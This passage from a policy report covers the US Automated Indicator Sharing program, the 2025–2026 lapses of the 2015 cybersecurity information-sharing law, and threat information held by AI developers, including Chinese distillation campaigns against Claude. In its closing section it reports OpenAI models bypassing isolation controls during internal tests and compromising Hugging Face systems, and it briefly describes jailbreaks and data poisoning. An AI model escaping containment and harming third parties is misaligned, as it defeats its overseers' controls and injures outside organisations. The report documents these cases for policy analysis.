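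CISA had also stopped promoting AIS in May 2022 without giving a reason, and at least one major organization found out about the system only through its own research. The inspectors repeatedly sought interviews with senior executives about the decision but never got one. They also could not establish what AIS cost, because CISA knew its total spending on information sharing, $31 million in 2021 and $35 million in 2022, but not how much of that went to AIS. CISA agreed to keep better accounts and to recruit participants, and said it was evaluating AIS and possible alternatives. The Record reported that the inspectors left the recruitment issue unresolved because CISA's reply did not mention any measures of performance.

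The fourth review, DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), covers 2023 and 2024. The inspectors asked 135 participants for their views. Ten replied, all from the private sector, and said AIS was useful and effective in protecting their systems. Their answers are more favorable than those from 2020, but few participants replied, and organizations that had found AIS useless had probably left by then. Participation fell to 88 in 2023 and rose to 105 in 2024, about a third of the peak.

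By this time CISA could estimate that AIS cost about $1 million a month to run. It told the inspectors that it had no immediate plan to close AIS and intended to connect it to a broader platform, Threat Intelligence Enterprise Services. It also hoped to recruit participants through that platform. The inspectors noted that the recruitment strategy they had recommended a year earlier was still unfinished.

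### The totals depend on one supplier at a time

The number of indicators shared rose from about 1 million in 2023 to more than 10 million in 2024. Most of the increase came from one private participant, a cybersecurity platform that joined in March 2024 and passes on what its customers contribute. According to DHS OIG, the platform supplied 89 percent of the public collection and 83 percent of the federal one.

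Without this participant, sharing grew by about 38 percent from 2023 to 2024, rather than the nearly 880 percent that the totals show. In 2024 the public collection held 4,955,678 indicators, the federal collection 5,319,753 and the third 6,151, including defensive measures. Subtracting the platform's share leaves roughly 545,000 public and 904,000 federal indicators. With the third collection, that makes about 1.46 million, compared with 1.05 million in 2023. Because the inspectors rounded the shares to whole percentages, the actual growth could be anywhere from 33 to 43 percent.

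Even that growth was mostly in the federal collection. Without the platform, the public collection grew roughly 6 percent, from about 514,000 to 545,000.

The totals also include many indicators twice. DHS OIG noted in 2020 that the numbers for federal agencies included the indicators that private participants received. In 2024 the platform's share was about 4.4 million in each of the two main collections, which suggests that they were the same indicators. The number of distinct indicators was probably closer to 5 million than 10 million.

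The 2022 collapse was almost entirely in the federal collection. FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* gives the federal figures as 9,484,158 indicators in 2021 and 413,834 in 2022. Subtracting these from the totals shows that the rest hardly changed, falling from about 404,000 to 396,000. The last column of the table gives the result of the same subtraction for each year with the necessary figures.

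| Year | Participants | Indicators, all collections | Indicators outside the federal collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 104 | 0.18 million | – |
| 2017 | 188 | 1.73 million | 332,000 |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.41 million | 408,000 |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.58 million | – |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.04 million | – |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.89 million | 404,000 |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.81 million | 396,000 |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.05 million | 528,000 |
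| 2024 | 105 | 10.28 million | 4.96 million (551,000 without the platform) |

The 93 percent fall mainly reflects one agency's decision about its own data, so it is weak evidence of how willing companies were to share or how much they received. The flow to companies was roughly level from 2018 to 2022 and somewhat higher in 2023. But the system should have grown, because Congress created it to draw in the private sector. Instead, the number of participants outside the federal government fell from 252 in 2020 to 71 in 2023.

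The platform that joined in 2024 may offer a better way to collect indicators. Its customers contribute through a product they already use, so they need not build their own connection to the government. But CISA again depends on a single supplier. If the platform left, the total number of indicators would drop by more than 80 percent, much as it did in 2022.

### Complaints about quality

The most persistent complaint is that the shared information lacks context. A security team cannot tell from an internet address alone whether the server sends phishing emails or controls malware, when it was last active, or which industries the attackers target. If the attackers have moved on and somebody else now uses the address, blocking it cuts off an innocent party. An analyst therefore has to look up each doubtful entry, and a large feed contains more of them than a small company can check.

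The *Joint Report on the Implementation of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2023), from the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, includes two departments' complaints about Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS). The Department of Commerce said that most AIS indicators needed additional data before anyone could use them, and Commerce used outside software to add that data. The Department of Defense objected that AIS offered only one all-inclusive feed, which users had to sort by hand to find what was relevant to them.

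Some indicators were wrong. Participants told DHS OIG that the public collection had contained harmless addresses, and that some agencies had submitted unconfirmed malware reports, which set off false alarms in other participants' security tools.

Some of the shared information came too late. In IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), the Treasury's security operations center said that information from CISA had reached it several weeks or months after the attackers were active. The center had given up its direct AIS feed in early 2020 and was getting the Department of Homeland Security's indicators through AlienVault, a service that combines feeds from many sources. Another Treasury office, which works with the financial industry, considered the information it received timely.

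CISA has responded to many of these complaints. It introduced the allow list after the reports of false alarms, and AIS 2.0 added fields for context and the opinion score so that recipients could ignore weakly supported entries. CISA also attributes part of the problem to commercial security products, many of which do not fully support the current version of STIX, and to some agencies' failure to include the markings that show where an indicator came from and when it was last active. These explanations are plausible, but the changes did not end the complaints. Commerce told the inspectors for the 2025 joint report, which covers 2023 and 2024, that many AIS indicators still lacked the context needed to judge their relevance.

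By their own counts, the agencies seem to have received little of what CISA offered. CISA made all of the 2024 indicators available to every participating agency. According to IC OIG, the Department of Energy received about 275,000 indicators from AIS that year. The Department of Justice received about 123,000, a third fewer than in 2023, even though the total had grown almost tenfold. The departments may count differently from CISA, but they do not seem to have received the millions of indicators added in 2024.

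### Research on threat feeds

Academic studies suggest that commercial feeds have some of the same weaknesses. *A Different Cup of TI?*, by Xander Bouwman and colleagues (2020), compared the indicators sold by two leading vendors. For the 22 groups of attackers that both vendors claimed to track, only 2.5 to 4 percent of the indicators overlapped on average. When both vendors had the same indicator, one published it about a month after the other on average. An earlier study of public and commercial feeds, *Reading the Tea Leaves* by Vector Guo Li and colleagues (2019), also found serious limits to their coverage and accuracy.

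The small overlap alone doesn't show whether sharing is valuable. Defenders may each see a different part of what attackers do, and so have a lot to learn from each other. But attackers may instead use most servers against only a few victims, so that a warning from one victim rarely helps the next. Feinstein's 2015 premise that intruders repeat their methods against different targets would then hold less well for addresses than for techniques. The delay is easier to interpret, because attackers can replace a server in much less than a month.

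Bouwman and colleagues also interviewed 14 security professionals who used paid feeds. The interviewees seemed less concerned about gaps in coverage than about saving their analysts' time. Similarly, AIS participants told CISA that the number of indicators bothered them less than the difficulty of finding those relevant to their industry. Some preferred smaller feeds made for their sector.

### The case for looking beyond AIS

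Defenders of the Act say that AIS is the wrong thing to measure. Wiley Rein's *IG Report Finds Cyber Info Sharing Works But Barriers Remain* (2024) reads the 2023 joint report as showing that sharing under the Act was adequate and that the most significant barriers were in AIS. The law firm has an interest in this reading, because its lawyers took part in the passage of the Act and were using the Act's record to criticize newer rules that force companies to report incidents. But the distinction between the Act and AIS is sound, because the Act also protects warnings shared outside AIS.

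Some of the other channels are large. In the electricity industry, devices at the edges of utilities' networks collect signs of attack, and government analysts look for patterns and send warnings back. The utilities in this program serve more than 80 percent of American electricity customers, according to the 2021 joint report from the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community. The Department of Defense exchanges threat information with its contractors, and the FBI sends alerts to companies. In May 2024 the Treasury started an automated feed for financial institutions that combines sources chosen for their needs. AIS participants had been asking for this sort of specialized service.

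The joint reports are also more favorable to the Act than the reviews of AIS are. In 2021, 2023 and 2025, the inspectors general concluded each time that sharing had improved over the previous two years. They found that agencies' sharing of indicators was generally timely and adequate, and in 2025 they made no recommendations.

These conclusions deserve less weight than their number suggests. In the 2023 report, IC OIG announced an improvement, although the AIS counts it gave for the period had dropped from 9.9 million to 0.8 million. Sharing could improve while the counts fell because the improvement was largely better access to tools inside the government, including a database of attack signatures on a top-secret network. That is little evidence about sharing with companies. The inspectors also used a lenient standard, counting sharing as timely if it happened "as quickly as operationally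 possible". The Departments of Defense and the Treasury could not say whether the information they received was timely, because they could not track it.

GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025) similarly concluded that policies and actions under the Act had "positively contributed" to sharing between the government and others. It argues mainly that the Act led to automated tools, and that before the Act, organizations outside the federal government had no readily available way to share. This overstates the change, because ISACs date back to the 1998 directive, and the electricity industry's ISAC has managed the utilities' program since 2014.

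### Why private sharing is hard to count

If most sharing happens outside AIS, a fair test of the Act would have to measure that sharing. But two banks that exchange a malicious address by telephone do not have to report the call or mention the Act, and they have good reasons not to publicize an attack. An ISAC can count its members and messages, but it cannot easily tell which warnings its members used. The effect of liability protection is even harder to observe, because it would consist of lawsuits that were never filed and warnings that lawyers would otherwise have blocked. Even inside the government, the Department of Commerce did not record how many indicators it took from AIS, although Congress required a count.

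Even a complete count of shared indicators would not measure their benefit. An indicator prevents harm only if it arrives before the attack, the recipient uses it, the attacker uses the server or file it identifies against that recipient, and the recipient's other defenses would have missed it. The AIS totals count only the indicators shared. At $1 million a month, each indicator would have cost about $11 in 2023 and a little over $1 in 2024. This apparent gain in efficiency came almost entirely from one platform's arrival, and nobody has shown that networks became safer.

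A few well-chosen indicators can be more useful than millions of others. DHS OIG gives the example of SolarWinds, a software company whose product attackers used to get into its customers' networks. After the breach, shared information about the malware led CISA and a military cyber unit to analyze its variants and trace where they came from. This is one of the few concrete uses of shared information in the reviews. It helped investigators understand a past attack, but the inspectors do not show that it stopped another.

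Senior prosecutors told the inspectors for the 2023 and 2025 joint reports that they could not recall a criminal case in which information shared under the Act was used as evidence. This offers some reassurance to privacy advocates who feared police use, although information can help an investigation without appearing at trial.

### What the Act caused

The government was already building an automated sharing system when Congress voted on the Act. The Department of Homeland Security had begun work on STIX and TAXII in 2012. In October 2015, two months before the Act passed, the White House budget office told federal agencies to work with the department on automated indicator sharing within a year. The Act made such a system a legal requirement and gave companies protection for using it, but some version of AIS would probably have existed anyway, so the Act does not deserve all the credit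 for what companies have shared since 2015 or all the blame for AIS's problems.

From 2016 to 2024, the number of AIS participants outside the federal government rose from 74 to 252, fell to 71 and recovered slightly. Changes in legal protection also cannot explain these swings, because the protection stayed essentially the same throughout. The reviews point to other causes, such as outreach, staffing, technical difficulties and the quality of the data. The protection may still have helped, since many of the 252 might never have signed up without it. But once companies had it, other factors determined whether they joined, stayed and contributed.

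The Act does not seem to have removed all the legal fears it addressed. Department of Justice officials told IC OIG for both the 2023 and 2025 reports that some companies still hesitated to share because they believed it might raise antitrust problems, even though Congress had granted an explicit exemption years earlier. The companies' lawyers may doubt that the exemption covers what they want to share, or may not know it well. Or the companies may have commercial reasons for not sharing and find legal ones easier to give. The officials did not say how many companies held this belief, so it may be rare.

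The low use of AIS therefore shows that the government failed to build a system to which many organizations wanted to contribute. It does not show that the Act failed, because the Act may have encouraged a good deal of sharing elsewhere. Those who call the Act a success can point to busy channels, but several of these are older than the Act, and nobody has shown how much less sharing they would carry without it. The reviews show at most that legal protection was not enough to make most AIS participants contribute.

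A better estimate would compare private sharing before and after 2015, but none of the reviews contains a count from before 2015. The nearest substitute is to look at what companies did when the protections lapsed in the autumn of 2025.

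## What happened when the Act lapsed in 2025?

The 2015 Act expired on September 30, 2025, and for six weeks companies shared threat information without its protections. Lawyers had warned that sharing might shrink. A senior official at CISA (the agency) said about a month into the lapse that sharing was "holding steady", and the head of an industry alliance saw little change a year later, but neither gave figures. Congress has since renewed the Act for a few months at a time, although the White House, a unanimous House committee and senators of both parties have backed a ten-year renewal.

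### Two lapses in five months

Congress had set the Act to expire on the last day of the government's fiscal year, so its renewal became part of the annual dispute over federal funding. In September 2025, the House passed a stopgap funding bill that also extended the Act, but the Senate failed to pass it (Mayer Brown, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses*, 2025). On October 1, the government shut down and the Act's protections lapsed.

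On November 12, a new funding law reopened the government and restored the Act through January 30, 2026. The Senate passed another funding bill with a further extension that day, but senators had amended it, so it had to go back to the House (Digital Policy Alert, *Senate passed Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2026 (HR7148)*, 2026). President Trump did not sign it until February 3. The new law extended the Act through September 30, 2026.

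This time, Congress acted early. Trump signed the next stopgap on September 2 (Williams, 2026, *Trump signs bill funding the government through December*). It extended the Act to December 11 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

| Dates | Status of the Act |
|---|---|
| December 18, 2015 – September 30, 2025 | In force |
| October 1 – November 11, 2025 | Lapsed for 42 days |
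| November 12, 2025 – January 30, 2026 | In force |
| January 31 – February 2, 2026 | Lapsed for 3 days |
| February 3 – December 11, 2026 | In force, with one extension in September |

Published accounts disagree about the number of lapses. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* (2026) describes the February law as if the Act had never lapsed, while Orrick's *U.S. Congress reauthorizes cybersecurity information-sharing framework in omnibus bill* (2026) reports that it expired on January 30. Matishak's *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (2026) refers to "a handful" of lapses. The dates show two lapses, as does Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

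On December 8, 2026, three days before the Act was due to expire again, the House introduced a bipartisan bill to fund the government through March 19, 2027. Matishak reports that the bill includes another extension of the Act, which would be the fourth since the original sunset.

### What a company lost

Suppose a bank sent a competitor the address of an attacker's server on September 29, 2025, and another address on October 2. The Act still protects the September message because it was in force when the bank sent it. The bank could still lawfully send the October message, but without the Act's liability protection, antitrust exemption or override of privacy laws. If the bank also sent the second address to the government, the Act's safeguards against public disclosure, loss of legal privilege and regulatory use did not apply.

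The lapse probably made little difference to companies that shared only server addresses with each other, since ordinary law probably allowed that. Mayer Brown pointed its clients to the antitrust agencies' 2014 policy statement, which was still available, and to a Justice Department paper on the Stored Communications Act. The lapse mattered more for the cases that had worried lawyers before 2015, such as sharing the contents of a customer's email.

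Contracts could replace some of the protections the companies had lost. Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015's Lapse?* (2025) advised companies to revisit their sharing agreements, record their reasons for sharing, and use legal privilege where they could. An ISAC's confidentiality rules, for example, bind its members whether or not the Act is in force. But a contract binds only its signatories, so it cannot stop a state attorney general from bringing an antitrust case or oblige a federal agency to refuse a records request.

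The Congressional Research Service noted that the Act's expiration might not affect the technology behind the government's own sharing system, Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), whose development began before the Act. A company could therefore stay connected to AIS during the lapse, but with less legal protection for what it sent.

### Whether the renewals reached back

The October 2 warning may have regained its protection later. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 119-37* (2025), the funding law of November 12, applies the Act's old sunset clause with January 30, 2026 in place of September 30, 2025. It sets no new starting date, so on that wording the Act ran without a break from December 2015. Another section treats the period covered by the funding provisions as having begun on October 1. Congress also renewed an unrelated provision of criminal law that had expired on the same day as the Act,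 but specified that this renewal "shall not apply retroactively". It would hardly have needed to add this if none of the renewals were retroactive.

One argument against applying the Act retroactively to the lapse is that courts usually want a clear statement before they apply a law to past conduct. Congress made such a statement in a section on closing out old Space Shuttle contracts, which it said should apply as if it had been in effect on September 30. It wrote nothing so explicit about the 2015 Act.

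The February law strengthened the case for continuous coverage by replacing the expiration date in the Act itself. In the text printed in PolicyRisk's *§1510 Effective Period* (2026), the clause now gave a single period from December 18, 2015 to September 30, 2026. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), calls the renewal retroactive to the original expiration, which would cover both lapses. That is probably the better reading, though a plaintiff could contest it.

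Even if it is right, it did not help a lawyer whose client asked on October 2 whether to send a warning. The lawyer could say only that Congress might restore the protection and might make it retroactive. A later law also cannot undo everything that happens in a gap. If an agency releases a company's report to the public while the exemption from public-records laws is suspended, renewing the exemption does not make the report secret again.

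### What companies did

Goodwin's *CISA 2015 Lapses With Reauthorization Uncertain* (2025) warned that the lapse could send "tremors through the foundation of public–private cyber defense". Mayer Brown said more cautiously that sharing "may be chilled". In May 2026, months after both lapses, the Congressional Research Service still wrote that without the Act's explicit authorizations, the private exchange of threat information and the market for security services "may collapse". Nothing resembling a collapse happened in the autumn of 2025, but that does not refute the warning, which concerned a future expiration that might last.

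The best observation from during the lapse comes from Nick Andersen, who ran the cybersecurity division at CISA. About a month after the Act expired, he told reporters that sharing between industry and the government was "holding steady right now" (The Record's *Cyber info sharing ‘holding steady’ despite lapse in CISA 2015, official says* (2025)). In the same conversation he called for a ten-year renewal. A decline would have helped his argument, so his report that there was none is somewhat more credible. But he credited the steadiness partly to his own agency's reputation, and he could see only what reached the government. He also expected trouble later, once the shutdown ended and the agency began longer conversations with security vendors.

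*CISA 2015 is reauthorized until January 2026* (2025), published on the law-firm blog Data Protection Report after the November renewal, similarly said that sharing had continued during the lapse but that companies had to reassess the risks.

Michael Daniel has a better view of sharing between companies because he leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose members exchange threat intelligence. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he said he had not seen "too much change" without a long-term renewal, but he thought the Act's "uncertain status" had possibly discouraged new organizations from starting to share, or from sharing more. His October 2026 remarks covered a year when the Act was mostly in force, so they are better evidence about the short renewals than about the lapse itself.

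None of these accounts includes a count of warnings before, during and after the lapse. A count would also be hard to interpret, because the government shutdown began and ended at the same time as the first lapse. If companies sent the government fewer reports that October, the reason might have been that the people who normally received them were furloughed. Daniel described a similar problem over the longer period. He said companies were getting fewer alerts from CISA because of cuts in staff and funding.

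The number of warnings could also have stayed the same while their contents changed. A cautious company might have kept sending server addresses, which carry little legal risk, but held back phishing emails that contained customers' names. Neither Andersen nor Daniel addressed this possibility.

Advocates for renewal have made stronger claims with less evidence. On November 1, 2026, 35 business groups wrote to congressional leaders that the speed of defenders' sharing "depends on the legal certainty" the Act provides. The parts of the letter quoted in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) describe how fast AI systems can now exploit software flaws, but give no evidence from the lapse that sharing had slowed. Wiley Rein credits the Act with a stronger response to Salt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state hackers that broke into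 American telephone networks. As evidence, it cites a speech in which an FBI official thanked the telephone companies for inviting the bureau's technical teams in. The quoted passage does not mention the Act, and companies could invite the FBI into their networks before 2015.

### Why six weeks is a weak test

As might be expected, established participants kept sharing information during the lapse. A bank that already belongs to an ISAC has signed the agreements, connected its equipment and learned whom to call. Stopping for a few weeks would take some effort and lose the bank the goodwill of members who send it warnings. Its lawyers could also reasonably expect Congress to renew a law with so much support, perhaps retroactively, so six weeks of sharing added little legal risk.

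A company that has never shared must spend money on agreements, training and equipment before it receives anything useful. It recovers that cost only over several years, so it will want to know whether the protection will last that long. This would explain the pattern Daniel thought he saw, with little change among existing members and possibly fewer newcomers.

The lapse is evidence that established sharing does not depend from day to day on legal protection. Andersen called the cooperation "relationship-based". The lapse provides much less evidence about whether those relationships would have formed without ten years of protection or would survive a permanent repeal.

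### The objection in the Senate

A ten-year renewal had support in both parties. In July 2025 the Senate Intelligence Committee put one into its annual bill (Friedman, 2025, *Senate Intelligence reauthorization bill features 10-year CISA 2015 extension*). In September the House Homeland Security Committee voted 25 to 0 to approve a bill by its chairman, Andrew Garbarino (Mondaq, 2025, *House Advances Key Cybersecurity Measures Ahead of September Deadline*). That bill would extend the Act through 2035 with some changes. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said in October that the White House wanted a ten-year extension with no other changes.

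The main obstacle to renewal was Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican who chaired the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. Paul had his own version of a renewal, but the committee postponed considering it. He wanted any long renewal to bar federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. He objected to the efforts of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, during the Biden administration, to influence how platforms moderated posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. The Biden administration denied infringing on free speech and said the work had ended.

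Gary Peters of Michigan, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Paul of confusing the Act with the agency that shares its initials. The accusation may miss the point, because Paul could have understood the difference and still seen a renewal many people wanted as a good way to pass limits on the agency. Trump's officials had also attacked the agency's past work on disinformation, but they wanted the Act renewed without conditions. The amendment would also have bound future administrations, so the current one's assurances were not enough for Paul.

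As chairman, Paul decided what his committee considered, and in 2025 he canceled a meeting at which Peters expected it to take up the Act. Peters and his colleagues then repeatedly asked on the Senate floor for a quick voice vote, which a single senator can block, and Paul blocked it each time. Senate leaders could have gotten around him only by devoting days of floor time to a full debate. Paul's objection therefore explains much of the lapse, but so does the low priority Senate leaders gave the Act, even though most senators agreed on it.

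The competing bills differ less than their names suggest:

| Bill | Length | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| Peters and Rounds, original bill | Through fiscal 2035 | None |
| Peters, Protecting America from Cyber Threats Act | Through fiscal 2035 | New name; protects sharing during the lapse |
| Garbarino, WIMWIG Act | Through 2035 | New name; some changes to the text |

Peters introduced the second of these in October 2025, during the lapse. Its sponsors evidently wanted to make retroactive protection explicit. Its new name may also have been meant to distinguish the Act from the agency. By October 2026, Garbarino's bill, the Widespread Information Management for the Welfare of Infrastructure and Government (WIMWIG) Act, had still not reached the House floor.

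Supporters then turned to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for decades. So many members want it to pass that they often accept unrelated provisions that could not pass alone. Supporters of an antitrust exemption for AI developers had the same idea. The House passed its version on July 22, 2026, with an extension of the Act through 2035. The Senate's version, which had failed a procedural vote eight days earlier, had no such extension. The 35 business groups wrote to the leaders of the two armed services committees because those leaders would negotiate the final text. But Paul had objected to earlier attempts to use the defense bill, and by December 8 the stopgap was the only renewal in sight.

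Paul will have less power over the renewal in 2027, when Democrats take control of the Senate. Matishak expects Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, a co-sponsor of Peters's original bill, to lead the committee. Paul will no longer decide what the committee considers, but like any senator, he can still refuse consent to a quick vote. Peters, the renewal's chief sponsor, is retiring.

### The argument over sunsets

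Congress gave the Act an expiration date because many members were uneasy about the powers it created (Lawfare, 2025). A law that sets aside privacy statutes is easier to accept for ten years than forever, and a deadline forces Congress to review how the law has worked. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, also describes the expiration date as a way to spur debate (CNAS, 2026). Without one, privacy advocates would have had to persuade a busy Congress to reopen a law that businesses liked.

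The deadline led to bills, some of which proposed real changes, but Congress enacted only new expiration dates. The deadline also gave leverage to a senator who objected to the agency's dealings with social media companies. That dispute held up a long renewal, though it had little to do with the questions from 2015. The deadline did not lead to a thorough review, which would have covered, for instance, how often prosecutors used shared information, something the Justice Department had not been tracking.

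The lapse hurt companies that were trying to plan. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) observed that short renewals and occasional lapses make it hard for companies to know whether they can rely on the law. This uncertainty matters most to organizations that have not yet started sharing, and a new law for AI developers might cover many of those. A ten-week extension, like the one from September 30 to December 11, protects the warnings sent in those weeks but hardly justifies building a system to send them.

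The Congressional Research Service pointed out that short renewals give Congress time to see how the Act works alongside newer rules, such as mandatory incident reporting. Daniel wanted a medium-term renewal for a similar reason, so that legislators could update the Act for AI without a deadline a few weeks away. Both arguments support renewing the Act for a few years, which is long enough to learn something. Renewals tied to funding bills have been much shorter, and each one has removed the emergency that might have forced a longer deal.

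Congress could also require a review without putting the protections at risk of expiring. The Act already requires inspectors general to report every two years, and in January 2026 Representative Clay Higgins of Louisiana proposed making the reports annual (Higgins (2026), in *Amendment to H.R. 7148*). Reports are a weaker check than a sunset because Congress can ignore them. For a stronger check, Congress could set an expiration date only for the disputed powers, such as the list of crimes for which police may use shared information, and make the protections for sharing permanent.

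Another remedy would be a grace period that protects new sharing for a year after the Act expires. With one in place, neither lapse would have left anyone unprotected, and Congress would still have faced a deadline. Congress might have treated the end of the grace period as the real deadline, but it would have had a year to get past a funding dispute or a single senator's objection. An expiration date other than September 30 would also have kept the Act out of the yearly shutdown fight.

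## What threat information do AI developers hold, and how do they share it now?

AI developers have only recently begun to share threat information. Six large American companies signed their first general agreement on it in March 2025, and smaller developers have few ways to take part. Developers also have more kinds of information to share than banks, whose warnings mostly describe attackers. A developer's warning may instead describe a fault in its own product.

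### Four kinds of information

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can see *signs of misuse*, meaning the accounts, payment patterns, network addresses and prompts of people who use the model to cause harm. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude models to carry out 80 to 90 percent of an espionage campaign. Anthropic's own monitoring caught the group, according to CNAS's *America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026). If a developer shares these signs, the targets can search their networks, other developers can look for the same group among their users, and the government can alert other targets. But sharing them requires the developer to admit that its product helped an attacker and to hand over records about customers, some of whom may be innocent. If the details leak, attackers learn which signals to avoid.

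Sometimes a developer and a victim each hold part of the evidence of an attack. *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) mentions malware from the fall of 2025 that called general-purpose AI models to write malicious functions on demand. The victim of such an attack has the malware, while the developer has the account that the malware used to call the model.

*Weaknesses in models and safeguards* include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, and data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful material in the data a model learns from. Other developers can try a reported jailbreak on their own models and block it. Sharing a jailbreak is riskier than sharing the address of a criminal's server, which is of little use to other criminals, because anyone who obtains the jailbreak can use it until the developer fixes the flaw. A developer that reports a weakness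 also reveals to competitors, and perhaps customers, that its safeguards failed.

Developers discover *dangerous capabilities* when they test a model, usually before release. A test may show that the model can break into well-defended networks or help a novice make a biological weapon. The government can prepare for this, as can other developers whose next models may have the same ability. When Anthropic found a large jump in hacking ability in its Mythos model, it first gave access to a limited set of partners, who used the model to strengthen their defenses.

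In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who leads a research center at Georgetown University, argues that developers can disclose most test results without hurting their competitiveness, because the results overlap very little with trade secrets such as training methods. She recommends giving results on cyberattacks, biological weapons and nuclear weapons directly to the government, since publishing them could endanger national security. A developer may still fear what the government will do with these results. Just Security reports that in 2026 the executive branch imposed export controls on Mythos and another Anthropic model for 18 days because of concern about their capabilities.

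*Dangerous model behavior* is harmful action that no user intended. In July 2026, OpenAI said that its models had bypassed isolation controls during internal cybersecurity tests and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026)). Hugging Face needed to know at once, and other developers that run similar tests could use the information to check their own controls. Such a report is usually less useful to attackers than a report of a jailbreak. But it is riskier for the developer, which has no outside attacker to blame and may be sued by the injured party.

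### The distillation campaigns

The best-documented misuse to affect several developers at once is distillation, in which someone sends a strong model many prompts and trains another model on the answers. Developers routinely distill their own models, and Toner notes that Google makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models this way. Academics also distill commercial models for research, which developers largely accept. Developers object when a competitor distills their models covertly and against their terms of service.

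In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Company | Exchanges | What it sought from Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, censorship-safe replies to political questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
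| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents, tool use |

The total averages about 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might reach through legitimate use. The accounts were identifiable by what they had in common. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst. One such prompt looks harmless, but in a distillation campaign, variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent synchronized traffic. Some of their prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer step by step, which produced material for training a model to reason.

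Anthropic identified the companies from network addresses, infrastructure and the metadata attached to requests. It traced the metadata to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. Some of the strongest evidence was therefore personal information, which a developer has to handle carefully when it warns others.

Google and OpenAI had made similar accusations on February 12, Google in a public report and OpenAI in a letter to a House committee. Toner considers Anthropic's report the most detailed of the three. The White House later accused China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models, according to *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a summary of the 2026 AI collaboration bill from Senator Adam Schiff's office. Distillation continued despite the publicity. Michael Kratsios,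 the White House science adviser, has said that Moonshot went on to distill Fable, a later Anthropic model, while developing its Kimi K3.

It is less clear how much the campaigns helped. Anthropic says that these companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Chris Meserole, the executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, testified that distillation had helped shrink the American lead from 12–18 months to 4–6 months. Toner agrees that Chinese companies are distilling American models but doubts that this is the main reason they keep up. She argues that distillation supplies training data for one part of a longer process, and that Chinese researchers are also innovative.

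Toner's more cautious view is probably the safer one. Anthropic can count the exchanges with Claude, but it can't see how much they improved a competitor's model. It also has a commercial interest in stopping competitors and has long supported export controls on chips, which its report defends. But its safety concern doesn't depend on how much the competitor's model improved. A distilled model can acquire dangerous skills without the original's safeguards, and if its developer releases it for download, nobody can monitor how people use it.

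### Why one company sees only part of a campaign

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the three companies used proxy services, which resell access to Claude and other leading models. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation prompts with unrelated customers' requests. When a developer bans an account in these networks, a new one replaces it.

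The services also spread their accounts across Anthropic's own platform and the cloud companies that offer Claude. A cloud company may have the sign-up and payment records for the accounts it hosts, while Anthropic has the records for accounts opened directly with it. OpenAI and Google each see only what the same service sends to their own models.

Suppose a service divides a campaign equally among three developers. Each developer sees only a third of the prompts and accounts, and that traffic may look too small or too varied to be a campaign. If the three compared payment details and network addresses, they might find the same cards and servers behind all of it. Anthropic describes similar cases, in which industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms and helped it work out who was responsible.

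Just Security lists information that American companies could usefully exchange to counter distillation, including signs of fraudulent accounts, the networks they come from, patterns of behavior and "hashed prompts". A hash is a short code computed from a text, so two developers can compare hashes to check whether they received the same prompt without showing each other what their customers wrote. But distillers vary their prompts, and changing one word completely changes an ordinary hash. Patterns of behavior are harder to disguise, but also harder to put into a standard format than a server address.

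The exchange would have to be fast. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Some of CISA's warnings took weeks to reach the Treasury, and a warning that slow would have arrived after the campaign had changed.

A shared list of suspect accounts would also have to be accurate. Toner warns that many methods of catching distillation are likely to flag legitimate customers too. A customer wrongly flagged by one developer can go to another, but if developers all act on the same list, a university laboratory that sends many similar prompts could lose access to every leading model at once. CISA keeps a list of harmless addresses to prevent similar errors in AIS, and the shared list would need something like it.

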